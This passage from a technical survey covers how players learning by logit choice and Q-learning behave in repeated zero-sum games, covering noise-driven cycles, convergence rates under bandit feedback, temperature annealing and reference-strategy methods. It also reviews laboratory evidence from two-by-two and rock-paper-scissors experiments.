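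The fluctuations also rotate, because when one player happens to favour an action, the usual cycle of responses follows. The correlation between a player's average now and s rounds later is about e^(−αs) cos(αβs). As under the flow, one cycle takes about 2π/(αβ) rounds, after which 0.2% of the correlation remains at τ = 1 and 53% at τ = 0.1. The fluctuations therefore have no visible rhythm at τ = 1, while at τ = 0.1 an observer would see several recognisable cycles in a row before they lost their timing.

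Identical players gain nothing from these cycles on average, because a and b are uncorrelated at any given moment. One player can make a net profit, however, when the two learn with different parameters. Sanders, Galla and Shapiro (2011) found this in *Effects of noise on convergent game learning dynamics*, which studied matching pennies under another rule, the lagging anchor. Under this rule, players adjust their strategies in the direction that raises their payoff and are also pulled back towards an average of their own past strategies. They computed the fluctuations from the same kind of variance equation and found noisy cycles around the equilibrium.

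The same calculation for logit choice shows who profits. If the players have precisions β₁ and β₂ and the same small α, the row player's average payoff per round is about

−αβ₁β₂(β₁ − β₂)/(4(1 + β₁β₂))

The more precise player loses, but only by a small amount. At α = 0.01, a row player with β₁ = 3 loses about four pennies per thousand rounds to a column player with β₂ = 1. The precise player reacts strongly to chance patterns in the opponent's play, so their own record comes to resemble those patterns. The opponent responds to that record, and together the two responses tend to favour the opponent.

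### Cycles sustained by noise

Galla (2009), in *Intrinsic noise in game dynamical learning*, found such cycles in rock-paper-scissors. Players use exponential weights with discounted totals and update once every N rounds, using the average payoffs from those rounds. The rule has no noise in the limit of infinite N.

Galla's main example has a precision of 0.1 on the totals and a memory loss of 1% per update, so the temperature at rest is 0.1. Without noise, the equal mixture is stable whenever the memory loss exceeds 1 − √(1 − 0.1²/3), or about 0.17%. The example is above that threshold, so play spirals in to the equal mixture. One turn takes about 108 updates, and each swing is about 40% as large as the one before.

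With finite batches, the oscillations never die out. Each batch gives the players a slightly inaccurate estimate of each other's strategies, which starts a small spiral. The spirals overlap and turn at roughly the same speed, so together they produce an irregular oscillation with a preferred frequency. Galla calls this resonant amplification, by analogy with models of animal populations in which chance births and deaths sustain cycles that would otherwise fade. The measured spectrum of the oscillations closely matched the theory, even for small batches.

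The swings shrink like 1/√N. Applying the matching pennies calculation to Galla's example gives a typical deviation of about 7 percentage points in the probability of playing rock at N = 10. Larger batches have about the same effect as smaller steps, making play steadier but learning slower. For small α, a player who updates every N rounds with step α fluctuates about as much, and forgets old play after about the same number of rounds, as one who updates every round with step α/N.

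These noise-sustained cycles are hard to distinguish from cycles caused by large steps, because both turn around the rest point at about the same speed. As α falls, however, cycles caused by large steps disappear below the stability threshold, whereas noise-sustained cycles only shrink, in proportion to √α. Without memory loss, the noise-free rule already drifts towards the edges, and Galla found that sampling noise speeds up this drift.

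### Seeing only the payoff of the action taken

In the rules above, players know what every action would have earned. A player who does not know the payoff matrix and cannot see the opponent's action learns only the payoff of the chosen action. The natural rule is to update that action's Q-value and leave the others unchanged. Leslie and Collins (2005), in *Individual Q-learning in normal form games*, show that learners who rely on such values cannot in general play a Nash equilibrium. At a mixed equilibrium, all the actions in use earn the same, so their values are equal and do not indicate whether to mix 50–50 or 40–60. Under logit choice, the learners can instead reach the logit equilibrium, where small differences between the values produce the right probabilities.

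Since the row player updates Qᵢ only when choosing action i, which happens with probability xᵢ, the expected change in one round is

αxᵢ[(Ay)ᵢ − Qᵢ]

If players updated every value in every round, the expected change in Qᵢ would not include the factor xᵢ. Under logit choice xᵢ is never zero, so the expected change is still zero only where Qᵢ = (Ay)ᵢ for every action, and the rest point is still the logit equilibrium. But the path towards it changes, because the values of rarely played actions go out of date. Suppose that at τ = 0.1 the row player values heads at 0 and tails at −0.3. The player then plays tails less than 5% of the time, so the value of tails adjusts about 21 times more slowly than it would with full information.

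Dividing the step by xᵢ restores the original flow, since an action that is chosen one time in 20 then moves 20 times as far when it is chosen. Leslie and Collins used this correction, and Michael Kaisers and Karl Tuyls named the result frequency-adjusted Q-learning in 2010. They had noticed that the standard flow for Boltzmann Q-learning does not describe the standard algorithm. In their version the step is

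α min(c/xᵢ, 1)

for some constant c below 1. Without the cap, at α = 0.01, an action with a probability of 0.1% would move by ten times the gap between its payoff and its value. With the cap, every action with a probability above c learns at the same expected rate, αc, and rarer actions still lag.

*Individual Q-learning in normal form games* uses stochastic approximation to prove that strategies converge to the logit equilibrium with probability one in two-player zero-sum games and in games where the players' interests coincide. When the players have different learning rates, strategies also converge in some other games where most learning rules do not.

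The correction usually adds noise. If the payoff of action i varies with the opponent's choices with variance σ², the unpredictable part of the change in Qᵢ has variance α²σ² per round under full information and α²σ²/xᵢ with the uncapped correction. For an action chosen 1% of the time, the variance is 100 times as large. Sanders and colleagues likewise report that, under their rule, payoff-only feedback seems mainly to enlarge the fluctuations. Near the even split of matching pennies, the correction adds no noise, because a player who wins with heads knows that tails would have lost, and dividing by a probability of one half makes up exactly for the missing update.

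### Learning without the correction

Near the same even split, the uncorrected rule follows the usual spiral at half speed, since players update each value in half of the rounds. Farther away, its behaviour depends on something that has no effect when players update every value: the common level of the Q-values. Let D be the row player's value of heads minus that of tails, m the average of the two values, p the row player's probability of heads and v the column player's probability of heads minus that of tails. The expected change in D per round is

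α[v − D/2 − m(2p − 1)]

If m is large and positive, the last term pulls the player towards an even split, because each action earns less than its value when tried. If m is large and negative, the player tends to get stuck on whichever action comes up first. That action earns more than its low value, so its value rises and the player chooses it more often, while the other action keeps its old value. The effect fades as the values approach the actual payoffs, but this may take a long time for an action the player rarely tries.

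Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss (2025), in *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning*, built a model of the uncorrected rule by replacing each random update with its expected value, which includes the factor xᵢ. They applied the model only to the Prisoner's Dilemma, which is not zero-sum. Each player received 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, and when only one defected, the defector received 5 and the other player 0. They used τ = 1 and α = 0.01.

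In its simplest form the rule ended at the logit equilibrium, where each player cooperates about 23% of the time, but by a different route from the standard flow. Goll and colleagues also studied a version that adds γ times the player's highest Q-value to each payoff, as Q-learning does when current actions affect later rewards. This term would not affect choice if players updated all the values together, because it would add the same amount to each, but it does when they update only the chosen action. The model predicts that the logit equilibrium loses stability through a Neimark–Sacker bifurcation at γ of about 0.75. For about two million rounds of one simulated run at γ = 0.8, the players appeared to have learned to cooperate, but they then fell into permanent oscillations. The standard flow, started from the same strategies, settles within a few hundred rounds.

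Long spells of this kind seem less likely in a zero-sum game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperators each earn 3 per round, so the value of cooperating stays high and they rarely try defecting. In matching pennies, a row player who keeps playing heads soon faces an opponent who plays tails. The row player updates the value of heads in almost every round, so it falls quickly and the player switches. This argument does not prove convergence, and the results for the Prisoner's Dilemma do not show whether the uncorrected rule converges in every zero-sum game.

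### How many rounds the guarantees require

Convergence with probability one says nothing about how long it takes. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Decentralized Best-Response-Based Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Stochastic Games*, bound the error after a finite number of rounds for a payoff-only rule with two step sizes. Leslie and Collins (2003), in *Convergent multiple-timescales reinforcement learning algorithms in normal form games*, had introduced the rule and proved that it follows the logit dynamic in the long run. Each player keeps a strategy x as well as the values Q, and in every round

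1. moves the strategy a small step towards the logit response, x ← x + η[L(Q) − x];
2. draws an action from x and sees its payoff;
3. moves the value of that action, and no other, a step α towards the payoff.

The strategy step η is much smaller than the value step α. (Chen and colleagues write β for η, but their β is not a precision.) The opponent's strategy therefore hardly changes while a player is learning the values, and even the values of rare actions have time to adjust, so the rule needs no frequency correction. In the 2003 version the ratio η/α shrinks to zero. Chen and colleagues keep it at a small constant, which lets them prove a fast rate.

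They measure the error by V, the Lyapunov function of the logit dynamic. When both step sizes shrink in proportion to 1/K, where K is the number of rounds, the expected value of V falls at least as fast as a constant divided by K. The mean squared distance from the logit equilibrium also falls at least this fast, because V is at least τ/2 times the squared distance. Smoothed fictitious play in matching pennies has the same rate, with averages whose variance is 1/(4t), even though its players see more than their own payoffs. With constant step sizes, the bound has one term that decays exponentially and one that does not vanish.

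The constants are enormous because the proof has to allow for the lowest probability the rule could give any action. With payoffs between −1 and 1 and m actions per player, that probability can be as low as 1/((m − 1)e^(2/τ) + 1). With two actions per player, the minimum is 12% at τ = 1, and the theorem then requires a value step about 19,000 times the strategy step. At τ = 0.5 the minimum is 1.8% and the required ratio is about 11 million. For matching pennies at τ = 1, the bound on V is about 2 × 10¹²/K. The theorem's contribution is the rate, since V cannot exceed 2.25 in this game and the bound therefore guarantees nothing until the players have played nearly a trillion rounds.

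A fixed temperature also leaves a bias that more rounds cannot remove. Exploitability is at most V + 2τ ln m, and the second term, the earlier bound for the logit equilibrium, remains as V goes to zero. Lowering τ reduces the bias but makes rare actions exponentially rarer, so the number of rounds this theorem requires grows exponentially as the target exploitability falls.

Chen and colleagues illustrated the bias in a game with three actions per player, in which the row player's payoffs are

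| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | N | 1 | −1 |
| Row 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Row 3 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

For large N the column player avoids column 1, and in the limit the equilibrium strategies are (1/3, 2/3, 0) for the row player and (0, 2/3, 1/3) for the column player. Logit choice cannot assign these zero probabilities. Chen and colleagues ran the rule 100 times for 2,000 rounds at each of several temperatures, with α = 0.5 and η = 0.01, and averaged the exploitability over the runs. The average at the end was higher at higher temperatures.

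The simulation also departs from the theorem in two ways. Its strategy step was one fiftieth of its value step, at least 2,500 times the ratio the theorem allows for three actions at any temperature up to 1. The players divided their Q-values by the norm of the Q-value vector before applying logit choice, so the effective temperature changed as they learned. Because the steps were constant, part of the remaining exploitability may be fluctuation rather than bias.

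## Lowering the temperature to reach the minimax equilibrium

At a fixed temperature τ, play settles at the logit equilibrium and gets no closer to minimax play. In the worked game with payoffs 2, −1, −1 and 1, the remaining exploitability is about 0.32τ at low temperatures. Players who start with a very small τ avoid most of this bias, but they learn slowly and their play may cycle. They can instead lower τ as they learn, or keep τ fixed and change the strategy that the entropy term pulls them towards.

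### Cooling while players learn

In the fast-slow scheme that Leonardos and colleagues propose, each player runs Boltzmann Q-learning and lowers the temperature slowly enough for play to approach each logit equilibrium before that equilibrium moves. Since every temperature has exactly one logit equilibrium, play follows a single path, which ends at the minimax equilibrium with the highest entropy. According to Garrido-Merchán, annealing, the gradual lowering of a temperature, works because this path exists.

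Leonardos and colleagues tried two temperature schedules in their asymmetric matching pennies game. The first started high and fell to zero, while the second started low, rose until about halfway through and then fell to zero. Play ended at the minimax equilibrium under both, but they do not prove how slow the cooling must be.

The Q-learning equations give a speed limit. Let z = (Qᵢ − Qₖ)/τ be the log-ratio of two of the row player's probabilities. If τ changes over time, z changes per round at the rate

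z' = (α/τ)[(Ay)ᵢ − (Ay)ₖ] − (α + τ'/τ)z

The last term pulls the player towards an even mixture. A falling temperature makes τ' negative, which weakens the pull. At α = 0.01, a temperature that falls by 1% per round cancels the pull, and play cycles instead of converging. The same cancellation occurs in exponential weights, which is equivalent to averaging payoffs with steps of 1/t while the temperature also falls like 1/t.

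Learning takes more rounds at lower temperatures. In matching pennies, stability requires a learning rate below about 2τ² when τ is small, so closing 99% of the gap to equilibrium takes at least 926 rounds at τ = 0.1 and about 92,000 at τ = 0.01. In a game whose logit equilibrium is biased, cutting the bias tenfold therefore takes about a hundred times as many rounds.

Random play further limits how fast τ can fall. Under smoothed fictitious play in matching pennies, noise typically leaves the choice probabilities about 1/(2τ√t) away from one half after t rounds, while the bias in other games is of order τ. These two errors shrink at the same rate when τ falls like t^(−1/4). On that schedule, each player's probability of heads is typically 5 percentage points from one half after 10,000 rounds, when τ is 0.1, and 1.6 points away after a million. If τ fell like 1/√t, the strategies would never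 settle, because the precision 1/τ would grow as fast as the noise in the averages shrank.

### Moving the reference strategy

Entropy pulls each player towards the uniform strategy, which is an arbitrary target. Perolat, Munos and colleagues (2020), in *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games*, replace it with a reference strategy, μ for the row player and ν for the column player. The row player's payoff for action i becomes

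(Ay)ᵢ − τ ln(xᵢ/μᵢ)

plus a term in y and ν that keeps the game zero-sum and that the row player cannot influence. At the rest point, xᵢ is proportional to μᵢ exp((Ay)ᵢ/τ). A uniform reference gives the logit equilibrium. If the reference is itself a minimax equilibrium that uses every action, the rest point is that equilibrium at any temperature, since all actions then earn the same and the exponentials cancel.

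The players don't know the equilibrium in advance, so they approach it in stages. They learn until play settles, make the resulting strategies their new references, and start again at the same τ.

In matching pennies with τ = 1 and references of 70% heads for the row player and 60% for the column player, the rest point is 65.4% and 44.7% heads. At this point, the row player earns 0.21 less from heads than from tails, which multiplies the reference odds of 7 to 3 by e^(−0.21) = 0.81 and gives 65.4%. The column player earns 0.62 less from heads than from tails, which turns odds of 3 to 2 into 0.81 to 1, or 44.7%. After this stage, the KL distance D from the even split has fallen from 0.108 to 0.055. A second stage ends at 55.4% and 39.5%, with D at 0.028.

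Ordinary exponential weights multiplies the same odds by the same kind of exponential, but uses the payoffs against the opponent's old strategy. It moves from 70% and 60% to 78% and 40%, and D rises to 0.20. Near the even split, a step of exponential weights multiplies the squared distance from that split by 1 + β², while a stage with a moving reference divides it by 1 + β².

The proof works in every zero-sum game. Let (x\*, y\*) be a minimax equilibrium and let (xₖ, yₖ) be the rest point of stage k. Taking logarithms of the rest-point equations and adding the two players' changes gives

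Dₖ − Dₖ₋₁ = −KL(xₖ‖xₖ₋₁) − KL(yₖ‖yₖ₋₁) + (1/τ)(xₖ·Ay\* − x\*·Ayₖ)

The last bracket is never positive, because y\* holds the row player to at most the value of the game and x\* guarantees at least that value. The distance therefore falls at every stage in which play moves. Perolat and colleagues prove convergence to the exact equilibrium when it is interior. They assume that players see expected payoffs and that each stage runs to its rest point. In practice a player stops each stage early and must decide when. A low temperature makes each stage more effective but slower.

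The method is mainly used for games too large for a table of probabilities, where a neural network represents the strategy instead. Averaging the strategies of many past networks is difficult, and a method whose current strategy converges doesn't need the average. Perolat and colleagues note that one earlier method, Neural Fictitious Self-Play, stored two data sets, 600 and 2,000 times the size of the game, to do this averaging.

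DeepNash, a program for the board game Stratego that Perolat and colleagues published in 2022, uses this approach. Stratego players cannot see the ranks of their opponent's pieces, so good play requires bluffing and therefore randomisation. The program plays against itself with the modified payoffs and periodically resets the reference to its current strategy. Cai, Farina and colleagues (2025), in *On Separation Between Best-Iterate, Random-Iterate, and Last-Iterate Convergence...*, describe its play as human-level. That result doesn't test the convergence theorem, because a neural network only approximates the learning rule. Zhang and Stella (2026), in *Teaching an Old Dynamics New Tricks*, add that the strength of the pull and the timing of the resets need careful tuning.

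Magnetic mirror descent, by Samuel Sokota and colleagues, also uses a reference, which acts as the magnet. In each round, the row player chooses the p that maximises

p·Ay − τKL(p‖μ) − (1/η)KL(p‖x)

The last term keeps p close to the current strategy x, and η sets the step size. The solution is proportional to [xᵢ μᵢ^(ητ) exp(η(Ay)ᵢ)]^(1/(1 + ητ)), so the new strategy balances the old one, the magnet and the current payoffs. Zhang and Stella note that the method converges to the logit equilibrium, so the bias remains when the magnet is fixed. Removing it requires lowering τ or moving the magnet. The step must also be small. In matching pennies, play converges only if 1 + η² < (1 + ητ)², which at low temperatures requires η to be below about 2τ.

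### Predicting the opponent's next strategy

An extragradient method allows much larger steps by having each player update twice in a round. Cen, Wei and Chi, whose saddle-point form of the logit equilibrium appeared earlier, apply the idea to the entropy-regularised game. The row player first computes a prediction x̄, and the column player likewise computes ȳ:

x̄ᵢ ∝ xᵢ^(1 − ητ) exp(η(Ay)ᵢ)

The row player then returns to x and repeats the update using the payoffs against ȳ. Responding to the opponent's anticipated strategy corrects most of the overshoot that makes single-step updates spiral outwards.

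In matching pennies at τ = 0.01 and η = 0.25, the single-step rule multiplies the squared distance from the even split by 1.058 per round, so play moves away from it. The two-step rule multiplies it by 0.936 and closes 99% of the gap in about 140 rounds. The Q-learning rule above took 92,000 rounds.

Most of this speed comes from the prediction and would survive without the entropy term, but matching pennies is an easy case. Cai and colleagues study optimistic multiplicative weights, which predicts by counting the latest payoffs twice and has no entropy term. Its strategies converge, but no single rate covers all games. In their example, the row player's losses are

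| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1/2 + δ | 1/2 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 1 |

At equilibrium, the row player uses row 2 with probability δ/(1 + δ), which is about 1% at δ = 0.01. Exploitability stays above a constant that does not depend on δ for a stretch of rounds whose length grows like 1/δ, although it is much lower in some earlier round. In 2×2 games with a fully mixed equilibrium, the lowest exploitability in the first T rounds shrinks at least as fast as T^(−1/6), but players who don't know the payoff matrix cannot tell in which round it occurred.

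The entropy term prevents such long delays because the factor 1 − ητ makes players gradually forget old payoffs. The guaranteed convergence rate is then proportional to ητ per round, and η does not depend on τ, so the number of rounds grows like 1/τ instead of 1/τ². Setting τ proportional to the target exploitability ε gives about 1/ε rounds, up to logarithmic factors.

Ma proves the same dependence on ε for zero-sum networks in which the players' actions can also change the state of the game. With N players, H stages and at most A actions each, the method needs about N²H³ ln A/ε iterations, where ε bounds what any one player could gain by deviating. All players must know the payoffs and the rules for moving between states, and must reveal their current strategies after every iteration. They also fix the temperature τ in advance, so a smaller ε requires a lower τ and a longer run.

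Fasoulakis, Markakis and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics*, leave out entropy and use a very large step for the prediction and a small one for the update. Exploitability then falls geometrically, but at a rate that depends on the game. Their proof of convergence to the exact equilibrium requires the equilibrium to be unique. They also show that players using this method can have regret, meaning that they do worse against some opponents than the best single action in hindsight.

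### Players who see only their own payoffs

All these extragradient results assume that players see the expected payoff of every action. Under bandit feedback, a player sees only the payoff of the action chosen. The average strategies can still reach an exploitability of order t^(−1/2) after t rounds, but the current strategies cannot. Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025), in *The Harder Path*, prove this with a family of games in which the row player loses 1 with these probabilities:

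| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 2/3 − ε | 1/3 + ε |
| Row 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The column player's minimax strategy is an even split for every ε, but the row player's depends on the sign of ε. When the column player splits evenly, both rows lose half the time whatever ε is, so the row player learns nothing about its sign. If the column player chooses column 1 with probability 1/2 + δ, row 1 loses with probability 1/2 + δ/3 − 2δε, and the row player needs about 1/(δε)² rounds to detect the sign of ε.

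A column player who could keep δ large would reveal an ε of order T^(−1/2) within T rounds, but the current strategies converge only if δ shrinks too. If δ and ε are both of order T^(−a), the condition T(δε)² ≈ 1 gives a = 1/4. Fiegel and colleagues prove this T^(−1/4) limit for the root mean square of exploitability, assuming that the row player never sees the column player's actions. For mean exploitability the limit is T^(−1/3), because the column player can concentrate the informative deviations in a few rounds.

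They also give two methods that match the limits up to logarithmic factors. In one, players usually play their best estimate of the equilibrium and occasionally explore. The players must explore in the same rounds, which requires a shared random number at the start, and must compute average strategies. The other method adds an entropy term with a fixed τ. Its distance from the logit equilibrium is of order 1/(τ√T) and its bias is of order τ, so τ should be of order T^(−1/4). This is the same trade-off as in the cooling calculation. With two actions per player, payoffs between 0 and 1 and a million rounds, the guarantee is a root mean square exploitability of at most 0.22. The lower bound for that case is about 0.0001, so the constants are far apart even though the rates match.

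Players must choose this τ for a horizon T set in advance, and the optimal guarantee holds only near round T. Lowering τ in proportion to t^(−1/4) during play would avoid both problems, but Fiegel and colleagues could not prove that play then converges. The logit equilibria sometimes approach the minimax equilibrium too slowly when one player's minimax strategy leaves out some actions.

The first proof for a cooled method replaces entropy. Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier*, use the logarithmic cost −Σ ln pᵢ introduced earlier. Maximising p·u + τΣ ln pᵢ gives

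pᵢ = τ/(λ − uᵢ)

where λ makes the probabilities sum to one. This is no longer logit choice. Suppose one of two actions pays 1 more than the other and τ = 0.05. Logit choice gives the worse action a probability of two in a billion, but the log-barrier gives it 4.8%. A player who learns from payoffs divided by probabilities needs those probabilities not to become tiny.

The players lower the temperature τ like t^(−1/4), with a logarithmic correction, and shrink their step sizes like t^(−3/4). If both use the method, then with high probability exploitability is of order t^(−1/4), up to logarithmic factors, in all rounds simultaneously. The players don't need to share a random number or know the number of rounds in advance. Fiegel and colleagues expect the constants in the theorem to be large.

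Maiti, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with Õ(T^(−1/4)) Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems*, obtain the same exponent with high probability when players choose points from convex sets instead of single actions. The two results are not directly comparable because these players observe the exact payoff x·Ay of their chosen strategies, not the payoff of one randomly drawn pair of actions.

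### Seeing the opponent's actions

A player who sees the opponent's action as well as the payoff can estimate each entry of the matrix separately. In the game above, the row player can estimate ε by comparing how often row 1 loses against each column. This works even if the column player splits evenly, because the effects of ε cancel only in the average over columns.

In *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games...*, Hait, Li and colleagues (2026) use this information to reach an exploitability of order t^(−1/2) with high probability. The players estimate the matrix, solve the estimated game with a log-barrier, and keep the solution for a period that doubles each time, so they update only about ln t times in t rounds. Checking a good pair of strategies requires data on bad ones, because a player can find out how much there is to gain by deviating from a pair of actions only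 if someone sometimes deviates. The log-barrier ensures that every action is played often enough to provide this data.

With d actions per player, their bound is of order d²/√t. *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (Zhang, 2026) improves it to √(d/t), which no method can beat by more than logarithmic factors. Players update auxiliary strategies by a corrected form of exponential weights, and they play a weighted average of these and an earlier, safer strategy. The constants are again large. With two actions per player and 90% confidence, the first phase lasts at least 3.9 million rounds and lowers the guaranteed exploitability only from 2 to 1.

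The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. Zhang worked out the dependence on d for the log-barrier method.

| Work | What players see | Error measure | Exploitability after t rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiegel and colleagues, 2025, lower bounds | Own payoffs | Root mean square; mean | t^(−1/4); t^(−1/3) |
| Fiegel and colleagues, 2025, entropy method | Own payoffs | Root mean square at a preset final round | d^(1/4) t^(−1/4) |
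| Fiegel and colleagues, 2026 | Own payoffs | All rounds, with high probability | d² t^(−1/4) |
| Hait and colleagues | Payoffs and the opponent's actions | All rounds, with high probability | d² t^(−1/2) |
| Zhang | Payoffs and the opponent's actions | All rounds, with high probability | d^(1/2) t^(−1/2) |

At these rates, halving exploitability takes 16 times as many rounds when players see only their own payoffs, and 4 times as many when they also see the opponent's actions.

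### Convergence without a temperature

Zhang and Stella avoid the temperature by returning to the Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamics, a flow from around 1950. Let gᵢ be the amount by which action i beats the player's average payoff, or zero if it does not. Then

xᵢ' = gᵢ − xᵢ Σₖ gₖ

Actions that earn more than the average payoff gain probability, and all actions lose probability in proportion to their current share. The probabilities stop changing only when no action beats the average, so the rest points are exactly the minimax equilibria. In matching pennies, when the row player plays heads with probability 70% and the column player with probability 60%, heads beats the row player's average by 0.12 and tails beats the column player's by 0.48. The row player's probability of heads therefore rises at a rate of 0.036, and the column player's falls at a rate of 0.288.

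Γ, half the sum of the squared gains, is a Lyapunov function in zero-sum games. For two players, its rate of decline implies that exploitability is at most 2/t at time t. This is slower than the exponential convergence of the logit dynamic, but the limit has no bias. The method also adapts quickly because it has no reference to reset. In a version of rock-paper-scissors with changing payoffs, it stayed closer to equilibrium than a replicator dynamic with a moving reference, which oscillated widely.

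The method gives up robustness to noise. In every round, players must observe a payoff for every action, each with a random error of standard deviation up to σ. Errors that make an action look better than average count as gains, while errors in the other direction count as zero, so they do not cancel. With two actions, this pulls strategies towards an even split, much as a positive temperature does, and smaller steps do not remove the pull.

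Zhang and Stella prove that, for a player with n actions, Γ eventually stays below (n − 1)√n σ/2. At n = 2 and σ = 0.1 this bound is 0.07, but a player could still gain up to 0.38 by switching, because Γ contains the square of the gain. The log-barrier method that Fiegel and colleagues published in 2026 drives exploitability to zero with high probability, even when payoffs are random and players see only the payoff of the action they chose.

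## What people do in repeated zero-sum experiments

Logit learning predicts that people's average play should lie near the logit equilibrium, which may be well away from minimax play, and that their round-by-round play should rotate around that equilibrium in a particular direction. Economists have tested the first prediction in games where the logit and minimax equilibria are far apart. Tests of the second come mostly from rock-paper-scissors, where the two equilibria both play each move a third of the time and so predict the same average play.

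### Average play in two-by-two games

*Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2x2-Games* (Selten and Chmura, 2008) reports experiments on twelve games with two actions per player and a single, mixed equilibrium. In Bonn, 864 students played in groups of eight, four as row players and four as column players. Each student kept the same role in the same game for 200 rounds. In every round, students played a random opponent from their group and then saw that opponent's choice and payoff.

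Six of the games are constant-sum. The two payoffs always add up to the same number, which is strategically the same as zero-sum. In game 1, for example, row 1 pays the row player 10 against column 1 and 0 against column 2, while row 2 pays 9 and 10. In all six, the logit equations reduce to

x₁ = 1/(1 + exp(11β(y\* − y₁))), y₁ = 1/(1 + exp(11β(x₁ − x\*)))

where x\* and y\* are the minimax probabilities of row 1 and column 1, and β is the precision per point. A point was worth 1.6 euro cents. A precision of about 1.1 brings the equations closest to the average play that Selten and Chmura list. Each cell in the middle three columns below gives the share of row 1, then the share of column 1.

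| Game | Minimax | Logit, β = 1.1 | Observed | β from row players alone | β from column players alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9%, 91% | 4%, 65% | 8%, 69% | 1.0 | 6.1 |
| 2 | 18%, 73% | 15%, 59% | 22%, 53% | 0.6 | −0.3 |
| 3 | 27%, 91% | 17%, 78% | 20%, 79% | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 36%, 82% | 28%, 74% | 29%, 74% | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 36%, 73% | 31%, 66% | 33%, 66% | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| 6 | 45%, 64% | 42%, 61% | 45%, 60% | 0.5 | 3.7 |

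The minimax prediction is off by about 10 percentage points (root mean square) and the logit prediction by about 3, but this comparison favours logit because β was chosen to fit these six games. The other six games are a fairer test. Each is a copy of a constant-sum game with a constant added to the row player's payoffs in column 2 and to the column player's payoffs in row 1, which leaves both equilibria unchanged, as explained earlier. With β still at 1.1, the logit prediction is off by 6 points in these games and the minimax prediction by 12.

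In all twelve games, students chose row 1 more often than the logit equilibrium predicts, which is unlikely to be chance. Play also differed within pairs of games for which both theories predict the same behaviour. Column players chose column 1 in 69% of rounds in game 1 and 56% in its copy.

Selten and Chmura originally judged logit less favourably. They reported a best-fitting precision of 8.84, at which the logit equilibrium is almost the same as minimax play, and ranked logit behind three rival models. In the first, players choose the best response to a sample of seven past choices by their opponents. In the second, they try each action six times and pick the one with the larger total payoff. The third, impulse balance, assumes that players settle where missed gains pull them equally towards each action, with losses counted twice.

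Brunner, Camerer and Goeree (2011), in *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2 X 2 Games*, found errors in the calculations. In the corrected results, minimax play fits clearly worst and the other four models fit about equally well. Selten, Chmura and Goerg (2011), in *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2x2 Games*, accepted the corrections but disputed that the four models were tied, because both sampling models still fit significantly better than logit over all the games. The two papers agree that logit fits better than minimax but disagree about whether it is the best model of people's errors.

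They also disagree about loss aversion. Brunner and colleagues found in other experiments that the rival models, including logit, beat impulse balance once they count losses more heavily, as impulse balance does. Selten and colleagues replied that in their own constant-sum games logit fits significantly better without loss aversion. This may be because row 1 in the table contains the row player's worst payoff, so loss aversion would make it less attractive, and logit already underpredicts how often it is played.

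### Estimating precision

Bland and Turocy (2024) compare two ways to estimate β by maximum likelihood, which finds the value that makes the observed choices most probable. One solves for the logit equilibrium at each β and compares it with the data. The other calculates what each action would have earned against the opponents' observed play, and estimates β from how strongly players responded to the differences.

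The last two columns of the table show the second method's estimates for each role separately. Most of the row players' estimates are close to 1, but the column players' estimates run from −0.3 to 6.1. In game 1, column 1 paid the column players only 0.13 points more per round than column 2, or about a fifth of a cent. If the row players had chosen row 1 in 9.1% of rounds instead of 7.9%, the two columns would have paid the same and the estimate would have been infinite. A negative value, as in game 2, means players more often chose the action that paid slightly less.

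β varies so much that one could object that logit fits better than minimax only because it has a parameter to adjust. Selten and Chmura therefore insisted on one β for all their games. *Stability of mixed-strategy-based iterative logit quantal response dynamics in game theory* argues instead that β is not entirely free, because iterated logit response no longer converges to the equilibrium when β is too high. But at β = 1.1 the iteration is unstable in all six constant-sum games, and in game 6 it becomes unstable at about 0.37. Either people adjust much more gradually than the iteration does, or the stability rule excludes the value that fits best.

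A more direct test is to change the stakes, since doubling all payoffs should have the same effect as doubling β. McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber tried this with asymmetric matching pennies games in *The Effects of Payoff Magnitude and Heterogeneity on Behavior in 2x2 Games* (2000) and found little support for the predicted effect. Their games had a unique mixed equilibrium, so they were at least rescaled zero-sum games. The model fitted the data significantly better when β could differ between players.

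Differences between players can hide the effect of stakes. Suppose half of a group has β = 1 and half has β = 5. When one action pays 0.1 more than the other, 57% of the group choose it, as if everyone had β = 3. When the difference is 1, 86% choose it, as if everyone had β = 1.8. If everyone did have β = 3, 95% would choose it. *Homogeneity Bias* notes that most experimental work nevertheless estimates a single logit parameter for all subjects.

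The model in which players respond to a sample of seven past choices avoids this problem. Its predictions depend only on which action is better against each sample, so doubling the payoffs does not change them.

Selten and colleagues point out that Brunner and colleagues' four estimates of β, from three data sets, ranged from 0 to 3.62. Some of that range may come from the units, since β is measured per point and a point can be worth different amounts in different experiments. Units cannot explain the estimate of 0, because β = 0 means random choice whatever a point is worth.

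### Rotation in rock-paper-scissors

In *Cycle frequency in standard Rock-Paper-Scissors games*, Xu, Zhou and Wang (2013) had 72 students at Zhejiang University play a constant-sum version of the game in twelve groups of six. A win was worth 2, a tie 1 and a loss 0. In each of 300 rounds, the computer randomly paired the members of each group, and each student then saw only their own result and their opponent's action.

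Over all rounds the students chose rock 36% of the time and paper and scissors 32% each, close to the equilibrium. Xu and colleagues plotted the six players' choices in each round as a point in a triangle and counted how often the point circled the centre. On average, the groups made a net 0.029 cycles per round from rock to paper to scissors (standard error 0.009), or about 8.5 turns in 300 rounds. Three of the twelve groups cycled in the opposite direction.

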